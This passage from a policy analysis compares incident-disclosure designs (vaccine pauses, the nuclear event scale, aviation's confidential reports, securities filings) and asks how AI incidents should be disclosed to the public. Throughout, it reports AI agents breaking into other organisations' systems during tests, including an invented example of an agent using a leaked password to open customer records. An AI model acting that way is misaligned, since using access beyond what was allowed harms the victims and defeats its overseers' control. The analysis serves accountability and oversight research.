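Liability is harder to deal with. California has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, so a company's lawyers have reason to keep its reports short. The Commission's reporting template makes clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That may reassure companies about the Commission, but it might not stop someone else from using the facts in a lawsuit. GovAI's safe harbours could offer stronger protection, though a broad one might let a careless company escape the consequences just by reporting quickly.

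### The case against

One of the Commission's stated aims for Article 73 is to "foster public confidence in AI technologies", according to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*. Reports that the public cannot read seem unlikely to produce *warranted* confidence. If the AI Office read none of the reports and nobody outside could find out, public trust in it would not change.

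Secrecy may also make the office less careful. In Alalawi and colleagues' model, regulators have a reason to do careful work only if people can see their record. Publicity can also affect companies. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested before SB 53, took a similar view. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach and listed sharing information with the public among the main ways to increase transparency. It also recommended collecting reports of harm, but mainly to monitor AI after its release, whereas many of the 2026 incidents happened in tests.

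Someone outside the regulator has to be able to tell when it has failed, but the public does not need to read every report. People could reasonably rely on a court, a parliamentary committee or an independent investigator that has read the reports and is free to criticise the regulator.

The EU's amended AI Act requires the AI Office to publish its decisions about certain AI systems that it supervises directly, including the names of the companies and any penalties. The office must also publish decisions to close a case without finding a breach, so outsiders could see its reasons. However, this rule applies only where the office has opened formal proceedings. If it received a report and did nothing, it would have no decision to publish, and outsiders could not tell whether the incident was harmless or the office had ignored it. A separate part of the Act governs enforcement against developers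 of general-purpose models.

The current investigation illustrates how little becomes public in the meantime. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, announced in Dublin that the AI Office had sent requests for information on subjects including security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. She did not name the companies, and the public learned their names from a journalist.

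California's yearly summary could mislead readers. The state must leave out companies' names and may count only critical safety incidents. If no breakout has met that definition, the first summary could show few or no incidents for a year in which AI agents broke into several organisations. Readers might take the low count as good news about AI, or as evidence that the state had missed everything, when it would mostly reflect the narrow definition.

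### Reports written for investors

Securities filings are a useful comparison because they are compulsory and public. Listed American companies must describe risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and may be liable if they mislead. Allmendinger and colleagues checked how often these filings had mentioned the kinds of harm that AI later caused.

Researchers collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases, and 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had supplied or used the AI involved. Two Claude models sorted the incidents and the warnings in the filings into 24 types of risk, and their labels closely matched a human's on samples of 100. The researchers could compare filings from before and after 1,901 of the incidents.

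| When the company's filings disclosed that type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

The filings covered 67% of system failures, such as crashes and false output, but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. For example, Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned investors about the type of risk involved when the Gemini chatbot told a student to die. But when changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80%, no filing included a matching risk.

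To check whether companies simply warn more often about common problems, the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents in the same year. By chance alone, companies would have warned beforehand about 54% of system failures and 29% of harms to society. They had actually warned about 62% and 1%. Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that filings record the risks that companies face and leave out harms that cost them little. This is roughly what one would expect, since the filings exist to inform investors.

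Coverage has improved, with the share of incidents whose risk type never appeared falling from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Readers may not be better informed, though, because a general warning was enough for a match. Earlier research on cybersecurity found that risk warnings became less closely linked to later breaches once official guidance led companies to include them regardless of their exposure.

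Companies reported the incident in their filings in only 33 of the 1,901 cases (1.7%), and in another 23 they revised a warning to refer to the technology or harm involved. They may have announced other incidents on their websites, so the 1.7% may understate the share they admitted. The databases also depend on news coverage, so the study cannot show how many incidents stayed hidden.

Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies should disclose harms to other people even when investors would not care, or that authorities should use fines to make investors care. Using fines would fit existing securities law, but the authorities would first have to find out about the harm.

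The study also had to leave out private companies, including OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet. Anthropic has filed to sell shares, and if it goes ahead, it will also have to describe its risks to investors. The break-ins its models carried out at other companies might be important enough to mention, but a false murder tip that the police never read probably would not be.

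## Disclosure designs compared across the cases

AI laws mostly specify what companies must tell officials, so companies still decide much of what the public hears. The earlier cases offer some guidance because people disclosed those incidents in different ways.

| Case | Who disclosed it, and when | Denominator | Who investigated | Closing decision | Trust in the product | Trust in the regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
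| Johnson & Johnson vaccine, US | CDC and FDA, about six weeks after authorisation | 6.8 million doses | The same agencies, with outside advisers | After 10 days; revised twice | Fell | More people reported a gain than a loss |
| AstraZeneca vaccine, Europe | National governments, then the EMA 11 days later | 20 million people | The EMA | Preliminary after 11 days; side effect confirmed in April | Fell | Hardly measured |
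| HPV vaccine, Japan | Health ministry, three months after a news story | None; frequency unknown | The ministry's committee | After more than eight years | Not measured; uptake fell below 1% | Not measured |
| Dengue vaccine, Philippines | Sanofi, 20 months after doctors' warnings | Trial rates | Congress, a hospital panel and the public attorney, separately | None that settled the deaths | Fell for all vaccines | Not measured well |
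| VAERS, US | CDC and FDA, continuously | None in the reports | Researchers using other data | None for most reports | Willingness fell in an experiment | Trust in the CDC fell in an experiment |
| Cruise crash | A magazine, after four days | Miles, from Cruise | Regulators, and a law firm Cruise and GM hired | Published report, then settlements | No lasting rise in fear nationally | Not measured |
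| Hugging Face break-in | Hugging Face, then OpenAI 10 days after the attack began | Number of agents, from METR | OpenAI, and METR for part | None by late November | Little change in one poll | Not measured |
| Anthropic break-ins | Anthropic, up to about eight months afterwards | 141,006 test runs, then 481 million transcripts | Anthropic, then METR | Anthropic's own assessment | Little change in the same poll | Not measured |

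The last column has only two results, and both are weak. The one from the vaccine pause relies on Americans' memory of how their own trust had changed, and the one from the VAERS experiment measures views of the CDC as a whole.

The cases also differ in too many ways to show which disclosure choice mattered. For example, the dengue vaccine warning came later in the rollout than the Covid-19 vaccine announcements and did wider damage, but it also followed a rushed campaign. Looking for evidence on each choice separately is more useful.

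### What a reporting system is for

Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim studied nine American industries, from nuclear power to healthcare, for *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. They identify seven choices that the designers of a reporting system have to make:

1. whether its goal is to learn from failures or to hold someone accountable
2. who files the reports and who receives them
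3. whether it covers safety, security or violations of rights
4. how far a danger must develop before it counts, from a hidden hazard to actual harm
5. whether reporting is compulsory
6. whether reporters can stay anonymous
7. what the recipient does with a report.

The first choice affects most of the others. A system for learning needs people to admit mistakes, which they are less likely to do if whoever receives the report can fine them. Wei and Heim find that few systems pursue both learning and enforcement, and suggest that governments may need a separate system for each.

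Neither goal requires public disclosure. Engineers can learn from a private file, and a regulator can punish a company in a confidential settlement. A third goal, keeping public trust in line with how well oversight works, depends mainly on what gets published. The evidence for the designs that might achieve it varies a lot.

| Design | Best available evidence | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Self-disclosure | Experiments | Trust in the operator |
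| Stating uncertainty at the start | Experiments | Trust in an official |
| Numbers with denominators | Field comparisons, and an experiment on raw reports | Accuracy of counts; trust in the CDC |
| An investigator independent of the operator | Argument alone | Nothing |
| A dated closing decision | Field comparisons | Vaccine uptake |
| Triggers fixed in advance | Field comparisons on compliance; argument on trust | Consumer complaints |
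| Confidential near-miss reports with published findings | Field comparison of aviation and rail | Participation |

### Self-disclosure

The experiments on self-disclosure found that it made operators seem more trustworthy, but none of them had a regulator reporting on someone else's product.

AI companies rarely acknowledge incidents in public. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built from news reports. The database's editors began recording official responses in 2023, and since then only 5.8% of new incidents have had one. The editors may have missed some responses, but the true share is probably still low.

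Richards and colleagues also found tentative evidence that organisations harmed by AI get fuller responses than individual users do. If so, the public will learn more from voluntary disclosure about break-ins at other companies than about harm to people who use chatbots. A company's choice of which incidents to announce can give a misleading picture even if it describes each one honestly.

### Stating uncertainty, and the nuclear event scale

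In the British vaccine experiment, giving a range and a reason for it limited the loss of trust when an official's estimate proved wrong. Nuclear regulators have faced the same problem during real accidents.

In 1990, experts convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's nuclear agency created the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES). It has seven levels, and according to the IAEA, each is about ten times as severe as the one below. Officials rate an event on its effects on people and the environment, damage to the barriers that contain radioactive material, and the loss of back-up protections. A near miss can therefore get a rating even if nothing leaks.

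On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power that cooled the reactors at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant. A week later the authorities provisionally rated the accident Level 5 on the international scale for nuclear events. On 12 April they raised it to Level 7, the same rating as Chernobyl. The industry ministry's notice, *INES (the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale) Rating on the Events* (METI, 2011), gives two estimates of the radioactivity released, equivalent to 370,000 and 630,000 terabecquerels of iodine-131. The threshold for Level 7 is several tens of thousands of terabecquerels.

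A rise of two levels implies an accident about a hundred times as severe. But Physics Today's *Japan raises nuclear crisis level to 7* (2011) reports that the authorities changed the rating because they had new data on the release, not because conditions at the plant had changed. Anyone who saw only the two numbers could easily have thought that the accident had become far worse in 25 days. The scale also stops at 7, so Fukushima got the same rating as an accident that released about ten times as much radioactive material, though METI stated this comparison prominently.

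Denis Flory, a senior IAEA official, later said that the scale had not worked as a communications tool during the accident (Dalton, *INES ‘Did Not Play Its Part’ In Fukushima-Daiichi Communications*, 2012). The IAEA's subsequent guidance, *The Use of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* (2014), sets out what officials could have known in the first days. The loss of cooling alone justified Level 3, but the size of the release was unknown, so the final rating could be as high as 7. Officials could have said "at least Level 3", then "at least Level 5" once it was clear that fuel had melted. The April rating would then have narrowed the earlier statement instead of contradicting it.

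The IAEA also tells officials to explain whether each revision reflects a change in the accident itself, new information, or a refined estimate. But it warns that frequent revisions can make it look as though nobody understands the situation. In 2013, after a tank at Fukushima leaked 300 tonnes of radioactive water, the agency advised Japan against rating each event in a series of similar ones, according to *Japan should stop 'confusing messages' on Fukushima* (2013).

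This advice is sensible, but it is based on experience, not measurements of trust. *The improvised expert* describes Fukushima as a lasting crisis of trust in the Japanese state. Several reactors had melted down, so trust would probably have collapsed regardless of the rating officials gave. The vaccine experiment is better evidence that stating uncertainty helps.

### Denominators, and a public-health approach to AI incidents

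Epidemiologists rarely know how many people have a disease, because some never get tested and test results arrive late. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, propose treating AI incidents the same way. The number of reports depends on how often the technology fails, how much people use it and what share of the failures anyone reports:

reports = true rate × amount of use × share reported

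Suppose that an AI system has these results in two consecutive years (the numbers are invented).

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 100 | 180 |
| Tasks | 10 million | 20 million |
| Share of incidents reported | 20% | 30% |
| Reports per million tasks | 10 | 9 |
| Estimated incidents, reported or not | 500 | 600 |
| True incidents per million tasks | 50 | 30 |

Reports rose by 80%, but the true rate fell by 40%. A newspaper with only the first row would report that the system was getting more dangerous. If the company also published the number of tasks, readers could see that the rate had fallen, but they would think it had fallen by only 10%.

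The share of incidents reported is the hardest of these numbers to find out, and it can reverse the conclusion. If that share had dropped to 15% in the second year, the true rate would have risen to 60 per million. At 18%, the rate would have stayed at 50. Researchers can sometimes estimate the share by comparing several sources. Dolbeer, whom Wei and Heim cite, estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the American aviation regulator.

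Abraham and colleagues tested how misleading news-based counts can be by comparing driverless-car incidents in the AI Incident Database with the collision reports that California requires from companies testing such cars. From January 2019 to February 2025, the two monthly counts were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.12. (The paper counts 85 months in this period, but there are only 74, so the exact correlation may be wrong.) The number of incidents in the database also stayed flat while the number per mile appeared to fall, though this could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27).

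Because exact rates usually can't be determined, Abraham and colleagues suggest that expert panels declare which of six phases a type of incident is in: not yet seen, rare, rapidly expanding, common and uncontrolled, common but controlled, or rare and controlled. Health agencies made similar declarations during the Covid-19 pandemic. A phase is easier to understand than a rate with a wide margin of error, and governments could match each phase to a response.

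The paper also illustrates the main danger. It places driverless cars in the "rapid expansion" phase in February 2025. It defines that phase as requiring incidents to grow faster than use, yet it attributes the growth in incidents to wider use. People who heard the label would probably think the cars were becoming less safe. No actual panel has tried the method. The researchers worked through the driverless-car case themselves, already knowing how it had turned out.

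Exact numbers can prevent misunderstandings, such as when people overestimated how many clot reports "a small number of reports" meant. In the VAERS experiment, however, adding a denominator did not stop the individual reports from lowering trust, and hesitant Germans trusted full figures no more than a slogan. The case for publishing exact numbers is therefore that they make trust more accurate, whether or not they increase it.

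### An investigator independent of the operator

An operator that investigates itself has an interest in a mild conclusion. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, therefore recommends an independent agency for AI incidents, modelled on the boards that investigate transport accidents. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes but cannot regulate airlines. Wei and Heim argue that this lack of regulatory power makes companies more willing to cooperate. A regulator may also be reluctant to investigate thoroughly, since a serious incident can make it look negligent.

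None of the studies of these cases tested whether people trust an outside investigator more. Outside investigators also vary in how independent they are. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assesses part of a report on the risks of Anthropic's models. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of that report, and Anthropic could have removed passages from the review or vetoed its publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

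The public can check such terms only when a review appears. If a company vetoed a harsh review, outsiders might never learn it existed, so the published reviews could be favourable on average even if every reviewer was honest. Jurkovic and colleagues expected later reviews to have different terms. The most important terms are those that decide who selects the evidence and who can stop publication.

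Investigators also need access that only the developer can give. The Decoder reports in *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* that METR wants investigators to establish whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. Outsiders could hardly learn that from a written summary.

Independence does not guarantee competence, either. The Philippine public attorney's office was independent of both Sanofi and the health department, but the autopsies it publicized on Facebook persuaded many people of a mostly false claim.

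### Dates and triggers fixed in advance

Japan's open-ended HPV vaccine suspension lasted more than eight years, while most European governments ended their AstraZeneca suspensions within hours of the EMA's statement. This comparison only weakly supports setting a date for a decision, because the two vaccines and the two emergencies differed so much. Irish uptake of the HPV vaccine kept falling after a clear European finding, so a decision alone may not restore confidence.

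A deadline can also force officials to decide too early. American regulators resumed use of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine after ten days, when the known rate of clots was about half the eventual rate. Officials can avoid much of this problem by promising to publish something by a certain date, even if only a list of what they still don't know. The IAEA similarly advises officials to keep communicating when nothing has changed, but to issue a final rating only when they are confident it will stand. In its April 2011 notice, Japan said a committee would set the official rating later, but gave no date.

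A trigger is a rule, written beforehand, that defines which events require a notice, a pause or an investigation. Without one, the public cannot tell whether a company that reports nothing has had no incidents or has chosen not to disclose them. If a company has a trigger and reports nothing, either nothing serious happened, the company failed to notice an incident, or it broke the rule. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, but its October account of the visa applications was a standalone report. Anthropic wants to publish such reports more often, and they appear to have no fixed trigger.

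Data-breach laws provide some evidence that precise triggers change what companies do. Wei and Heim cite Kesari's finding that complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average when companies had to report breaches to state attorneys general. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report thefts even when the thieves also took the key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. These results concern harm to consumers, so the claim that precise triggers improve public trust is still supported only by argument.

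Fixed rules also miss incidents that nobody foresaw. California's AI law did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, and the federal crash-reporting order did not cover Waymo's cars passing stopped school buses. The nuclear system partly addresses this problem, because the IAEA encourages countries to share information about any event rated Level 2 or above and about lower-rated events that attract international public interest.

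### Aviation's confidential reports

In December 1974 a TWA airliner crashed. Two months earlier a United Airlines crew had an incident that foreshadowed the crash, but United shared the information only within the company, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. In May 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, recounts that the programme received no reports in six months. The pilots' union objected to its members reporting their own mistakes to the agency that could punish them.

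The space agency NASA does not regulate airlines, so it took over in 1976. The FAA still pays for the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), and NASA runs it as an independent third party. A report goes through several steps:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other worker describes an unsafe event or situation to NASA.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. If they see an urgent hazard, they can alert the FAA, an airport or a manufacturer.
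3. If the report needs fuller analysis, an analyst may phone the reporter for details.
4. Staff remove everything that could identify the reporter, return the part of the form with the name on it as proof of filing, and destroy the original.
5. The anonymous version goes into a database that anyone can search.

If people who unintentionally break a rule file a report within 10 days, the FAA waives the fine or licence suspension in return, though it may still find that they broke the rule. The waiver does not apply to crimes, accidents or people with a violation in the previous five years.

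The system received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023. By then NASA had received more than two million reports and issued 7,436 alerts. After one alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to repaint and move a marking that pilots could misread in bad weather. NASA cannot order such changes, so it depends on others to make them.

The rise from no reports to hundreds a month suggests that it matters a great deal who receives them, but officials also strengthened the protection from penalties, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects. A railway version of the system, also run by NASA, has done much worse. Only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Confidentiality and a neutral recipient are evidently not enough if the industry does not want to take part.

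Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would transfer easily to AI. Developers compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details, and the AI industry has almost no unions to help run such a scheme. AI incidents can also happen in any sector, so the relevant information is spread among many more people. CSET adds that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare.

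Another difference is that ASRS protects individual workers, while the AI laws mostly deal with reports from companies. A company that escapes a large fine by reporting gains much more protection than an engineer who reports a mistake and keeps their job, so the public has more reason to object. A closer copy of ASRS would take reports from engineers and testers.

The anonymous reports in the ASRS database share many weaknesses with those in VAERS. The FAA warns that most are unverified and that many events go unreported, so the reports are generally unsuitable for measuring trends. Neither NASA nor Wei and Heim report any measurement of how the system affects public trust.

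Aviation has a sensible division between secrecy and openness. Workers report near misses in confidence, but the public can read what they said, and a separate board publishes its investigations of accidents. The AI laws do almost the opposite, because companies report the most serious incidents to officials in confidence and mostly don't have to report near misses.

### A vague notice and a full one

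Suppose that an AI company discovers that one of its agents has broken into another company's database. It could publish this:

> During recent testing, we found a few cases in which an AI agent acted unexpectedly. The impact was minimal. We take safety extremely seriously and have strengthened our safeguards. We will share more when appropriate.

Or it could publish this on 12 March:

> On 3 March, during a test, one of our AI agents used a leaked password to enter another company's customer database and opened 212 records. We have found no sign that it copied or changed them, but two hours of logs are missing, so we cannot rule this out. We discovered the break-in on 9 March, cut off the test's internet access that day and told the other company on 10 March. We have searched all 40,000 runs of this test and found two more attempts, both unsuccessful. We checked our search by planting examples,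 and it found about 80% of them. We have not yet searched our other tests. Our published rules require a notice within three days of discovering that an agent has entered another organisation's systems without permission. An outside laboratory is investigating. It chooses which records to examine and can publish without our approval. By 30 April it will publish its conclusions or a list of what it still does not know.

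Readers of the full notice can estimate that there were about four attempts (3 ÷ 0.8 = 3.75), or roughly one in 11,000 runs. They can also see that the company took six days to notice the break-in, which is evidence about its monitoring, and three more to announce it, which is evidence about its candour. People who heard only that Anthropic had taken "two months" to report a false police tip could not tell how much of that time was spent noticing the incident and how much announcing it.

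No one could later disprove anything in the vague notice, so a careless company could publish it as easily as a careful one. The full notice is riskier to fake because the other company knows when it got the call and the laboratory can contradict the rest. The full notice still leaves out the victim's name and the flaw the agent used.

Openness would hurt the company, since being frank about drawbacks can put people off a product, as it did in the Danish vaccine experiments. The full notice could also help someone sue. No experiment has compared notices like these for AI. Many people would read only the headline, so the company should mention the break-in there.

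### When users check the regulator's record

In Alalawi and colleagues' model, regulators have a reason to regulate properly if enough users refuse to use AI when the regulator's record is bad. This is an argument for publishing evidence about regulators as well as products. If all developers comply, a regulator gains *bx* − *c* by regulating properly, where *b* is its funding, *x* is the share of users who respond to its record in this way, and *c* is the cost of regulating properly. In one set of simulations, *b* is 4 and *c* is 0.5, so the regulator gains as long as more than one user in eight responds this way. In these simulations, regulators regulate properly, developers build safe systems and users trust them.

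In another set of simulations, *c* is 5 and the gain is negative even if every user responds to the record. Discerning users then can't get the regulator to regulate well. When the AI is risky but still worth using, their caution can reduce adoption without producing good regulation. This result may matter in practice because testing advanced AI systems is expensive. If the model is right, governments should pay for testing or make it cheaper, as well as publish the results.

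The researchers also tried rewarding regulators for every unsafe developer they caught. This can produce a cycle in which regulators become strict, developers start to comply, and there is soon nobody left to catch. The regulators then stop checking, and unsafe developers return.

The public could make the same mistake if it judged overseers only by the incidents they announced, since a good regulator may have few to announce. A regulator's record should therefore include the checks that found nothing. Alalawi and colleagues suggest that evaluators register their planned tests in advance, which would let outsiders see whether the evaluators ran them. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts was useful evidence of this kind, although it came after the incidents and the company chose its scope.

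### Where the comparison with vaccines breaks down

Most of the evidence on disclosure comes from vaccines, and AI differs from them in at least three ways that affect these designs.

AI has no agreed denominator for incident rates. One dose of a vaccine is much like another, so regulators can count doses. An AI "task" might be a one-line question or several days of work by hundreds of agents, and companies could choose whichever unit made their rate look lowest. Anthropic's rate of break-ins was about one in 47,000 or one in 120 million, depending on which transcripts one counts. Nobody knows how many people use deepfake tools, so Abraham and colleagues estimated use from the number of people who had bookmarked the software on GitHub.

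AI products also change quickly. American regulators needed eight months and 14 million doses to learn that clots after the Johnson & Johnson vaccine were about four times as common as the first six cases had suggested, and they could learn this because the vaccine stayed the same. The earliest of Anthropic's four break-ins, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. By the time Anthropic published its assessment in September, the British government had already had an incident while testing a later model, Claude Mythos 5. A decision to close the investigation of one model may be of little use in judging the next, so investigators need to establish whether the cause lies in the model, its training or the way the company runs its tests. All four of Anthropic's break-ins happened because a test was wrongly connected to the internet, a finding that stays useful when the model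 changes.

The third difference is that AI developers hold most of the evidence about their own failures. Doctors, hospitals and patients can report a vaccine's side effects without asking the manufacturer, and researchers can check medical records. Outsiders usually cannot see an AI agent's logs unless the developer lets them. This makes an independent investigator more important for AI than for vaccines, and easier for a company to obstruct.

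The logs do give AI one advantage over vaccines. After noticing a new kind of failure, Anthropic could search hundreds of millions of old transcripts for other examples. Vaccine regulators have no comparable record of what happened after every dose, so they have to rely on someone connecting an illness with an injection and reporting it.
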